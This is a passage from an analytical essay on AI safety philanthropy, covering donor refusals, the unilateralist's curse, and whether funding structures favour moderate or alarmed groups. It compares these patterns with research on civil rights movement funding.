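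AI Safety Camp looked for donors with a matching view of the risk. Its tenth edition included advocacy for slowing AI down and research on the limits of controlling it. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* suggested that the camp might be a priority for donors who were unsure which approach to alignment would work, or who thought that nobody would solve the problem in time.

AI Safety Camp did find a donor. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp, all from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz, who sat on that track, had publicly praised the camp. But $110,000 of that was a matching pledge. During its appeal for the twelfth edition, the camp could still claim up to $90,000 of the match by the end of March 2026. A later version of the appeal listed $50,000 remaining, so other donors were evidently giving, but slowly.

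AI Safety Camp's costs probably explain its trouble raising money better than its views do. With $300,000, the camp could pay stipends for 40 projects, and one organiser calculated that stipends made up 76% of the cost of a fully funded camp. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* (2025) argues that many capable people would take part unpaid, although around $1,000 makes a real difference to some. The camp had already limited stipends in its 2025 edition to people from low-income countries.

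The camp may have survived when CAIP did not because it could shrink in this way. Green-Lowe had also considered cuts, but CAIP had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress, and he thought they would lose credibility without the policy and organising staff behind them. A group that needs $1.6 million to operate at all can close while some donors are still willing to fund it.

### Replacing Good Ventures' money

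Good Ventures had not judged the groups to be bad in the areas it withdrew from in 2024, so other donors should have found it relatively easy to fund them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on animals, described its position a few months later. The table also includes Lightcone, based on SFF's published recommendations.

| Work affected | New money | Amount | Timing |
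|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities: insects | The Navigation Fund | Unpublished | Within months; lasts through 2026 |
| Rethink Priorities: wild animals and other invertebrates | None secured | – | Still short after a few months |
| Rethink Priorities: digital minds | Some, from unnamed donors | Unpublished | Within months; no long-term commitment |
| Lightcone | Tallinn, through SFF | $513,500, then $1.31m | 2024 and 2025 |
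| Lightcone | Moskovitz, through SFF | $3.01m | 2026 |

Rethink Priorities worried more about the long term than about the next year or two, when it expected some donors to remain interested. Its estimate of the funding it had lost for work on digital minds was partly speculative, since Good Ventures had never promised to fund that area. Tallinn's grants to Lightcone may not strictly have replaced lost funding, because he might have supported the organization anyway.

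Moskovitz had hoped that someone who felt strongly about insects would take over that work, and he thought his dominance in these fields made them less attractive to other donors. The Navigation Fund's commitment is some evidence for his view, but Rethink Priorities found no donor as reliable for work on wild animals. Good Ventures later became open to funding research on digital minds, and Moskovitz to funding Lightcone, but an organisation that could not survive a wait of a year or two would have closed by then.

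### Why one refusal leads to others

The remaining donors often have too little money. Open Philanthropy told applicants that the other philanthropists it advised each gave far less than it did and usually wanted to fund only a narrow subset of its recommendations. To cover one year, CAIP would have needed eight grants at the LTFF's usual maximum of $200,000, or about 60 grants of Manifund's average size. The former employee's best guess was that all donors together spent about $20 million a year on direct AI advocacy, so CAIP was asking for 8% of the total. Many foundations and company matching schemes cannot give to a 501(c)(4), whatever they think of its work.

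Donors also ask the same people for advice. One SFF recommender told CAIP they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. Macroscopic consulted its advisers before refusing. Scott Alexander was a recommender in the SFF round that gave CAIP money, and later declined to support it himself. MIRI also declined, and it supplied two of the six Main Track recommenders for SFF's next round. A group that has annoyed one well-connected person may therefore get several refusals that look independent.

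Donors can learn from each other's refusals even without speaking to each other. When CAIP appealed to the public, one commenter warned that anyone who gave now would be backing a group that nearly all the better-informed donors had rejected, and that those donors might know of serious problems they could not discuss publicly. Green-Lowe agreed that such problems would be good reasons to refuse, but said nobody had told him of any.

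The commenter's reasoning is sound if the refusals are independent. Suppose five donors each approve 40% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones, and an applicant's project is equally likely to be good or harmful. If four donors judge it separately and refuse, the fifth should lower the probability that the project is good from 50% to about 16%. But if one donor investigated and the other three copied the answer, the four refusals contain no more information than one. The probability should then fall only to 40%, so a fifth donor who doesn't know about the copying will be much too pessimistic.

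Some grants also depend directly on other donors, as AI Safety Camp's matching pledge and its $7,000 on Manifund did, so an applicant who loses one donor can lose two grants.

### When one optimistic donor is enough

Having many independent donors makes a good project less likely to fail for lack of money, but it also makes a harmful one more likely to be funded, as SFF's separate budgets do. In the same example, each donor has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project. If all five decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

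A good project's chance of finding a donor also rises, from 40% with one donor to 92% with five. If projects needed two approvals, the harmful project's chance would drop from 41% to 8%, and the good project's from 92% to 66%. If all the donors copied one of them, the chances would be 10% for the harmful project and 40% for the good one, the same as with a single donor. The shared references that may have hurt CAIP would also stop some projects that deserve to be stopped.

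Whether to let any one donor fund a project alone or to require two approvals depends on how much damage a harmful project does. Ignoring the cost of the grants, and assuming good and harmful projects are equally common, letting one donor act alone is better if a harmful project does less than about 80% as much harm as a good one does good. AI Safety Camp easily meets this condition, because the worst likely result is some wasted money and a few disappointed participants. Lobbying may not, because a clumsy group could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that Congress leaves in place for decades.

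Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should discuss their reasons with each other, or give some weight to the group's judgment before acting alone. For a donor considering CAIP in May 2025, that judgment was hard to find out. A donor who refuses because money is short or the gift isn't tax-deductible has not judged the project harmful. Open Philanthropy and Longview both told CAIP that they valued some of its work, so a ninth donor who took their refusals as warnings of harm would have misread them.

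### Helping applicants find a second donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes lists of what its recommenders would fund with a larger budget. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), SFF reran the simulation once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $10 million, then listed groups whose additional recommendation came to at least $100,000 or 10% of their request. CAIP would have received nothing from the extra $5 million. It would have received $90,000 from the extra $10 million, enough for about three weeks of its 2025 budget, so a donor who looked up these results would have had little reason to rescue it.

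The following year, the larger scenario in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) was $15 million, of which METR would have received $1.21 million and MIRI $160,000. The lists are useful for a donor who trusts SFF's recommenders and has no time to investigate, and they help groups that SFF liked but could not fully fund. They do not help a group that the recommenders misjudged, because the software reuses the same curves. SFF asks donors who act on the lists to get in touch, but the 2025 edition gives no figure for donations prompted by the 2024 edition.

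Referrals can reach donors with different tastes, and applicants can let Open Philanthropy share their materials, which saves them from writing another long application. But those donors reject most referrals, which a reply in *lukeprog's quick takes* described as a large disincentive for founders. Lightcone Commons sends one application to several donors at once. Shared applications would do more good if donors wrote down their own opinions before reading anyone else's, because otherwise the first refusal could influence the other donors sooner.

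A donor who rejects a project could also help by saying publicly that the project was good but unsuitable for them. The commenter who warned against rescuing CAIP noted that an Open Philanthropy grantmaker had done this for Lightcone, and took the lack of a similar statement about CAIP as a bad sign. Longview had emailed CAIP, "We think CAIP is doing good work," and offered to consider recommending it again if it survived. Green-Lowe published the email only after CAIP had closed.

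## What the division of donors rewards in speech and belief

After eight refusals, CAIP might reasonably have wondered whether a calmer message would have raised more money. Even if each donor prefers groups that share its level of alarm, alarmed groups could still end up with less money, because the donors who like them have less to give. Groups would then have a financial reason to sound calmer, whatever they believed.

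### Sorting and a penalty at the same time

An applicant's expected funding is the chance of a grant from each donor multiplied by the grant's size, summed across donors. Suppose one large donor makes grants of $1 million and one alarmed donor makes grants of $300,000. A moderate applicant has a 30% chance with the large donor and a 20% chance with the alarmed one, for an expected $360,000 (0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $300,000). An openly alarmed applicant has a 5% chance with the large donor and a 40% chance with the alarmed one, for an expected $170,000.

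Both donors prefer applicants who resemble them, so this is a clear case of sorting. But the alarmed applicant gains only $60,000 from the alarmed donor's preference and loses $250,000 from the large donor's. The alarmed donor would have to make grants of $1.25 million to close the gap, at which point both applicants could expect $550,000. Alternatively, four alarmed donors giving $300,000 each would almost close the gap, and five would more than close it.

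If the donors decide independently, the moderate applicant has a 44% chance of at least one grant and the alarmed applicant has a 43% chance. Counting funded groups would therefore show no penalty for alarm, even though alarmed groups would receive less than half as much money as moderate ones. An alarmed protest group that can run on $300,000 would be about as likely to be funded as a moderate group of the same size. But a laboratory that needs $1 million could get it only from the large donor, which is one-sixth as likely to fund an alarmed applicant as a moderate one.

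The real difference in grant size is probably larger. Based on figures in an updated Manifund table, the average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving and $400,000 at SFF. With the same invented chances, the moderate applicant's expected grant would be $620,000 and the alarmed applicant's $250,000. These averages are rough, since a few very large grants raise Coefficient's average and SFF also funds causes other than AI. Manifund now expects SFF to give $64 million in 2026, about twice its earlier forecast, presumably because Moskovitz joined the round.

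The chances of a grant are much harder to estimate. The LTFF's published acceptance rates do not separate alarmed applicants from moderate ones, and neither does Muehlhauser's statement that Open Philanthropy declines most proposals. To calculate separate rates, a researcher would need the donors' lists of rejected applicants. Someone who did not know which groups got money would then have to rate how alarmed each one sounded before it applied, because a refusal might make a group more outspoken. Even these rates would leave out groups that expected a refusal and never applied.

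Rare gifts from individuals could also change the result. If alarmed applicants had a 1.2% chance of a gift as large as the $15.6 million cryptocurrency donation MIRI received, and moderate applicants had no such chance, the $190,000 gap in the original example would disappear. Nobody can estimate such a small chance from a handful of cases, and most groups cannot plan a budget around it.

Alarmed groups also compete for the smaller donors' money with groups that could probably get Coefficient's money but prefer not to take it. Habryka complained in 2024 that METR and the Alignment Research Center, by avoiding Open Philanthropy's money, absorbed a large part of what other donors had to give. METR has since received more than three times as much of Tallinn's SFF money as MIRI. METR's reasons for avoiding Coefficient may be excellent, but its choice leaves less of Tallinn's money for groups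 that Coefficient would refuse.

### Which groups survive and grow

Donors can change the field by selection, letting some groups grow faster than others, without pressuring any grantee or changing anyone's mind. Suppose alarmed and moderate groups start with equal numbers of staff, and the alarmed groups grow by 20% a year and the moderate ones by 50%. After five years, alarmed groups employ about a quarter of the field's staff, although none of them has closed, shrunk or softened its message.

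Researchers could test for selection against alarm by recording how alarmed each group sounded when it started, then comparing the budgets of groups that do similar work over several years. Nobody appears to have published such a study. The fourteen groups compared earlier are a poor substitute because all of them were still operating in 2026, which excludes any group that closed for lack of money, such as CAIP. CAIP's closure would be weak evidence of selection against alarm anyway, given the doubts about its management.

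Campos and Schiff write that from 2015 onwards, influence shifted away from the circle around MIRI and towards people who thought the technical problems were less difficult and expected AI to improve gradually. Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Campos and Schiff write that this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways, including through the training, conferences, fellowships and new organisations it paid for. It also gave MIRI millions of dollars in those years, so it changed the balance mainly by paying for growth elsewhere.

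The shift had causes besides money. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two leading figures with this less pessimistic outlook, each led OpenAI's safety team at some point and had access to some of the best models for their research. Their kind of work would probably have attracted researchers even without Open Philanthropy. Campos and Schiff name Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, as the third leading figure. The funder and some of the researchers therefore shared a view of the problem, which makes it hard to tell how much the grants changed the field's outlook.

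### What groups say in public

Adaptation is harder to see than selection, because a group that softens its message has no reason to say so. The best evidence would be a group's statements from before and after it gained or lost a donor, along with old drafts or anonymous accounts of what its staff had wanted to say.

Habryka's accusations against Open Philanthropy are largely about grantees adapting to unspoken conditions, which affect only the kind of grantee who "gets the hint". For example, he expected policy groups to avoid engaging with the political right for fear of losing all their funding. The Horizon fellows' regular contact with Republicans is evidence against the strongest version of this claim.

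A theory of unspoken limits is difficult to test because it predicts that nobody will find a written instruction. Outsiders could still check its predictions that Open Philanthropy will reduce its support for groups that cross a limit and that groups will become blunter once they no longer need its money.

The Center for AI Safety provides a partial test of the accusation that Open Philanthropy blocked plain warnings to policymakers. The critic who made the accusation also described a circle around Open Philanthropy whose members checked with each other before saying or doing anything, and criticised action more readily than inaction. The critic suspected that the centre's 2023 statement on extinction would never have appeared if its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been deeply involved in that circle. But Open Philanthropy had recommended more than $10 million for the centre by then, which evidently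 did not prevent the statement. Hendrycks may have taken the money while keeping his distance from the circle. Other groups could still have learned to be careful from the exit grant five months later, whatever Open Philanthropy's reason for ending its support.

Groups can also soften their language to satisfy a restriction that no donor has set. If the director of a small nonprofit reads Habryka's list of excluded people and removes the word "extinction" from the group's website, the public hears a calmer message whether or not Habryka was right. Accusations against donors may therefore cause some of the caution that critics blame on donors. A donor who wanted blunt grantees would probably have to say so repeatedly and then fund a few conspicuous ones.

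Habryka also had the impression that FAR.AI had been quite unhappy with Open Philanthropy for pushing it away from research it considered important and towards bringing new people into the field. FAR.AI does not appear to have replied in public. Its plans for 2026 combined research with training, which is consistent with the group having given in to some pressure or having always wanted to do both. Habryka alleged pressure over the group's activities, and did not suggest that anyone had asked it to sound less worried.

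Muehlhauser listed grantees and staff who had criticised AI companies. He called the list a convenience sample, meaning that a colleague had gathered examples that were easy to find. Even a few good examples disprove the claim that grantees never dare to criticise the companies, but they don't show how many other grantees stay silent or what the critics left out. Any grantees who stayed silent to please Muehlhauser had misjudged him, since he wanted more criticism.

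Criticising the donor may be riskier than criticising an AI company. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that this was much less true of Good Ventures. He also guessed that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz. But Moskovitz later gave Habryka's own group, Lightcone, $3 million through SFF. Lightcone had already lost funding when Habryka wrote, however, so he had less to lose than the head of a group that still depended on Good Ventures.

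### What staff believe and whom groups hire

Someone who softens a public statement to please a donor still knows what they think. A change in private belief would be more serious, because donors and policymakers rely on the field's experts to tell them how large the risk is. A researcher could detect such a change by surveying the same people anonymously before and after they changed employers or funders. A single survey, such as the one at the summit, cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

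If funding changes beliefs, it probably does so through colleagues. The forecaster in an earlier example averaged her own 70% with her colleagues' 20% and arrived at 45%. In an office where the average was 40%, she would have arrived at 55%, even if she heard no new argument and felt no pressure. Anyone who partly defers to others, as Muehlhauser does, can be affected this way, and a large funder has some influence over who those others are.

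Critics have accused the field of thinking too uniformly, but they disagree about the cause. The critic who mentioned the habit of checking with colleagues thought that Open Philanthropy had an "intellectual monoculture" and pressured people around it to conform. Campos and Schiff mention a similar complaint about AI safety in general, and attribute the uniformity partly to the rationalist culture that developed around MIRI. That culture is older than most of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so money cannot be the only cause. Employment also doesn't seem to change everyone's views, since Muehlhauser says his inside view has stayed the same since 2010.

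Beliefs can also spread from staff to donors, as Tuna's growing sense of urgency suggests. Habryka worried about donors influencing staff. He expected Open Philanthropy's staff to become worse at estimating the value of grants where Good Ventures had strong opinions about reputation, because repeated disagreement would damage a relationship they needed to keep. This is plausible, but outsiders can't compare the estimates staff made with those they would have made for a different donor.

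Hiring could have a larger effect than persuasion, since newcomers soon outnumber everyone else in a fast-growing field. An employer might choose candidates who sound measured because it expects its donors to prefer them. A researcher could test this by sending employers matched applications that differ only in what the candidate has said publicly about AI, or by comparing the past statements of the people employers hired with those of the people they rejected. No study of either kind seems to have been published.

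The evidence about hiring is mostly anecdotal. The same critic of Open Philanthropy thought its leaders had steered many talented people towards testing AI models and designing voluntary safety policies for AI companies, and blamed a tendency to trust the companies. The critic also proposed asking what percentage of a supposedly bipartisan group's staff are Republicans. That percentage could at least be measured, because many American states record voters' party registration.

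Career staff might make a group milder even if its donors had no opinion about its tone. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of sociology lecture slides, describes research by Suzanne Staggenborg on American pro-choice organisations. She found that professional activists tended to make their organisations more formal, which helped those organisations survive bad periods. She also found that professional organisations moved towards more conventional tactics. An AI safety group that hired experienced managers and policy staff could change in the same way. Researchers would then need to separate the effect of having money at all from the effect of any particular donor's preferences.

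### The claim that donors pay the whole field to be alarmed

Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blames American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by a few billionaires. Weiss-Blatt concludes from her mapping of the field's donors that the movement is "a top down one". Their accusation is broader and has little to do with how donors divide grantees among themselves.

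The argument that AI safety funding favors worried people is stronger if it doesn't assume a conspiracy. Donors in AI safety pay people to reduce a danger, so someone who concludes that the danger is negligible has nothing to propose to them. An employee who reaches that conclusion has a reason to leave, or at least to keep quiet. Even if everyone who remained were completely sincere, the field would still contain far more worried people than a random group of equally informed experts.

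Suppose 1,000 researchers carefully study the risk of catastrophe from AI, and 900 put it at 1% while the other 100 put it at 25%. If only those 100 take jobs in AI safety, the typical estimate in a survey of the field will be 25%, the same as the median in the summit survey. The average of all 1,000 estimates is 3.4%. An outsider who assumed that the field's opinion represented everyone who had studied the question would overestimate expert concern about sevenfold.

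The way Tallinn and Moskovitz divide grantees can't be evidence against this argument. Whether they split those hundred researchers by level of alarm or share all of them equally, the other 900 would still be missing. Even a complete list of rejected applicants would not help much, since people who think the risk is negligible rarely apply for money to reduce it.

The early history of the field is better evidence, and it counts somewhat against the critics. MIRI was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of highly capable AI. According to Campos and Schiff, it turned to the dangers in 2005 after its staff realised that such a system could do enormous harm. The field then had only a small group of private donors, and Open Philanthropy would not start its AI programme for more than a decade. MIRI's founders therefore became alarmed before there was much money in the field, though this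 is weaker evidence about people who joined later, when the field could offer a career.

Some of the most prominent people worried about AI also don't depend on these donors. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, left Google in 2023, citing growing concern about the risks. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. The executives might benefit from making their products sound powerful, so the professors are probably better witnesses. Donors helped make the statement possible by funding the center, but they presumably did not pay most of the signatories.

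Technical researchers have a financial reason to conclude the opposite, that the danger is small. Campos and Schiff describe AI companies as offering extremely high wages that nonprofits and universities cannot match, so a machine learning researcher who reached that conclusion could earn more by joining a company and building AI. This incentive is weaker for philosophers and policy analysts, who may have no such offer, and for safety researchers at the companies, who can be both alarmed and well paid.

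Sacks's evidence about public opinion is weak. He cites polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides how much American philanthropists spend on AI safety. To connect the gap to that money, Sacks would need to show that American opinion worsened as the spending rose, or worsened most among people who had heard the funded groups' message. Adelstein pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which the billionaires don't talk about. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, more people would presumably be talking about extinction.

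The critics are probably wrong that donors created the fear of AI, but right that the funded field is not a representative sample of expert opinion. This matters more in AI safety than in most charitable work because mistakes take longer to discover. Campos and Schiff contrast it with environmentalism, where campaigners can measure carbon dioxide, water quality and wildlife. Extinction could happen only once, and if it never happens, nobody will know whether the grants prevented it, so a field that overestimated the danger could go on doing so for a long time.

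Donors could reduce the problem by paying for work whose results might be reassuring, and they already do some of this. Epoch AI could report that AI progress is slowing, and METR could find that a new model is less capable than people feared. Neither group has to believe the risk is negligible to publish such a result. But paying a committed sceptic to make the best case against the whole field would test the critics' claim more directly than paying for measurements of AI systems.

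### Two studies of civil rights funding

Sociologists have had a similar argument about who started the American civil rights movement. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in the 1970s that professional organisations, with paid staff and outside money, accounted for much of the activism of the previous decade. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this in 1986 by combining newspaper reports of protests with records of funding. According to *Organizational Issues*, they found that the protests came before the outside money.

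AI safety developed in nearly the opposite order. A few wealthy donors supported research institutes for about two decades before public campaigning became common. Campos and Schiff date that change to the period after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Weiss-Blatt's phrase "top down" therefore fits AI safety better than it fits the civil rights movement. The field's warnings could still be true, since rich people can notice a real danger early.

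Jenkins and Eckert also asked whether wealthy patrons had bought off the movement or steered it. They found that funding went mainly to the more moderate organisations, especially as protest continued past the mid-1960s, and declined after 1973, once disruption had subsided. They concluded that this money "channelled" organisations in a moderate direction. But some patrons gave to militant groups, apparently because they wanted to support them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black Power" agenda. If AI safety followed this pattern, donors would make the moderate groups larger without silencing the campaigners.

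There is stronger evidence of adaptation from earlier in the century. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) once campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence, but the Garland Fund, a foundation, wanted it to concentrate on school desegregation. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis argued in 2019, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy recounts, that the fund's money gradually shifted the agenda of the NAACP, which badly needed it. The NAACP's leaders could accept this shift and still believe that protection from violence was the first civil right. Habryka similarly claimed that a donor had changed FAR.AI's work without changing its beliefs, though he offered far less evidence.

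In a 1984 article, Herbert Haines asked whether radical groups helped or harmed the finances of moderate ones. He called this influence a "radical flank effect", which is positive when a threat from radicals makes patrons more willing to support moderates and negative when radicals provoke a backlash against everyone. He found that funding for the whole movement, and for moderate groups in particular, increased between 1950 and 1970, and concluded that militancy had helped the moderates.

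His 1988 book, which Morgan (1990) reviews in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, tracks the outside income from 1952 to 1970 of seven organisations, ranked from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957. After 1965, income fell for the two most radical groups, SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE).

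This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Morgan notes that 46 percent of the income data was estimated or missing. Haines had no income figures for the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims, whose militancy was part of his argument. The Urban League also dominates the totals. In the *Organizational Issues* slides, the scale of the chart for all seven groups goes up to $16 million a year, while $3.5 million is enough for a chart without the Urban League. Haines counted government money as outside income, so the growth of federal social programmes could explain part of the moderates' gain.

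Donors also left radical groups for reasons other than the groups' demands. CORE lost several major Jewish contributors from its advisory board after a member of one of its chapters made antisemitic remarks, JTA reported. One prominent figure in Jewish philanthropy said he had switched his support to the Urban League and another fund. In a table of the groups' incomes, this would look like a move from a radical group to a moderate one, but the reason is closer to Moskovitz's complaint about having to answer for people he found objectionable.

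If Haines was right, the expected-funding calculation leaves out how one applicant's campaigning affects other groups' grants. Suppose the alarmed applicant's campaigning makes the large donor more worried and raises each moderate group's chance of a $1 million grant from 30% to 40%. Each moderate group can then expect another $100,000. With two such groups, the $200,000 gain exceeds the $190,000 that the alarmed applicant gives up by being alarmed, so a campaign to halt AI could increase the field's total funding even while reducing the campaigner's own.

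Coefficient Giving's AI commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while MIRI and PauseAI were campaigning for a halt. But AI also improved quickly in those years. Berger came to take short timelines more seriously, and that explains the increase at least as well as any reaction to the campaigners does.

The comparison with civil rights has other problems. Patrons of the 1960s had seen riots and may have supported moderates in the hope of restoring order, whereas PauseAI's protests threaten nobody. Tallinn and Moskovitz also supported AI safety before its campaigners were prominent, so they did not need a radical group to get their attention. Some donors own AI shares, and a halt would directly reduce their value, which gives these donors a reason to avoid radicals. Churches and trade unions that supported civil rights did not have this reason.

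AI safety funding is also more concentrated. The civil rights groups drew on individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and governments, so a trend in their income reflected many separate decisions. Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of AI safety's money, and a few people there could reverse a trend within a year. Civil rights patrons could also see segregation for themselves, whereas AI safety donors have to rely on experts, many of them their own grantees, to judge a danger that may not yet exist. Haines, Jenkins and Eckert studied income and protest, and their methods would not have detected money changing what experts believed.
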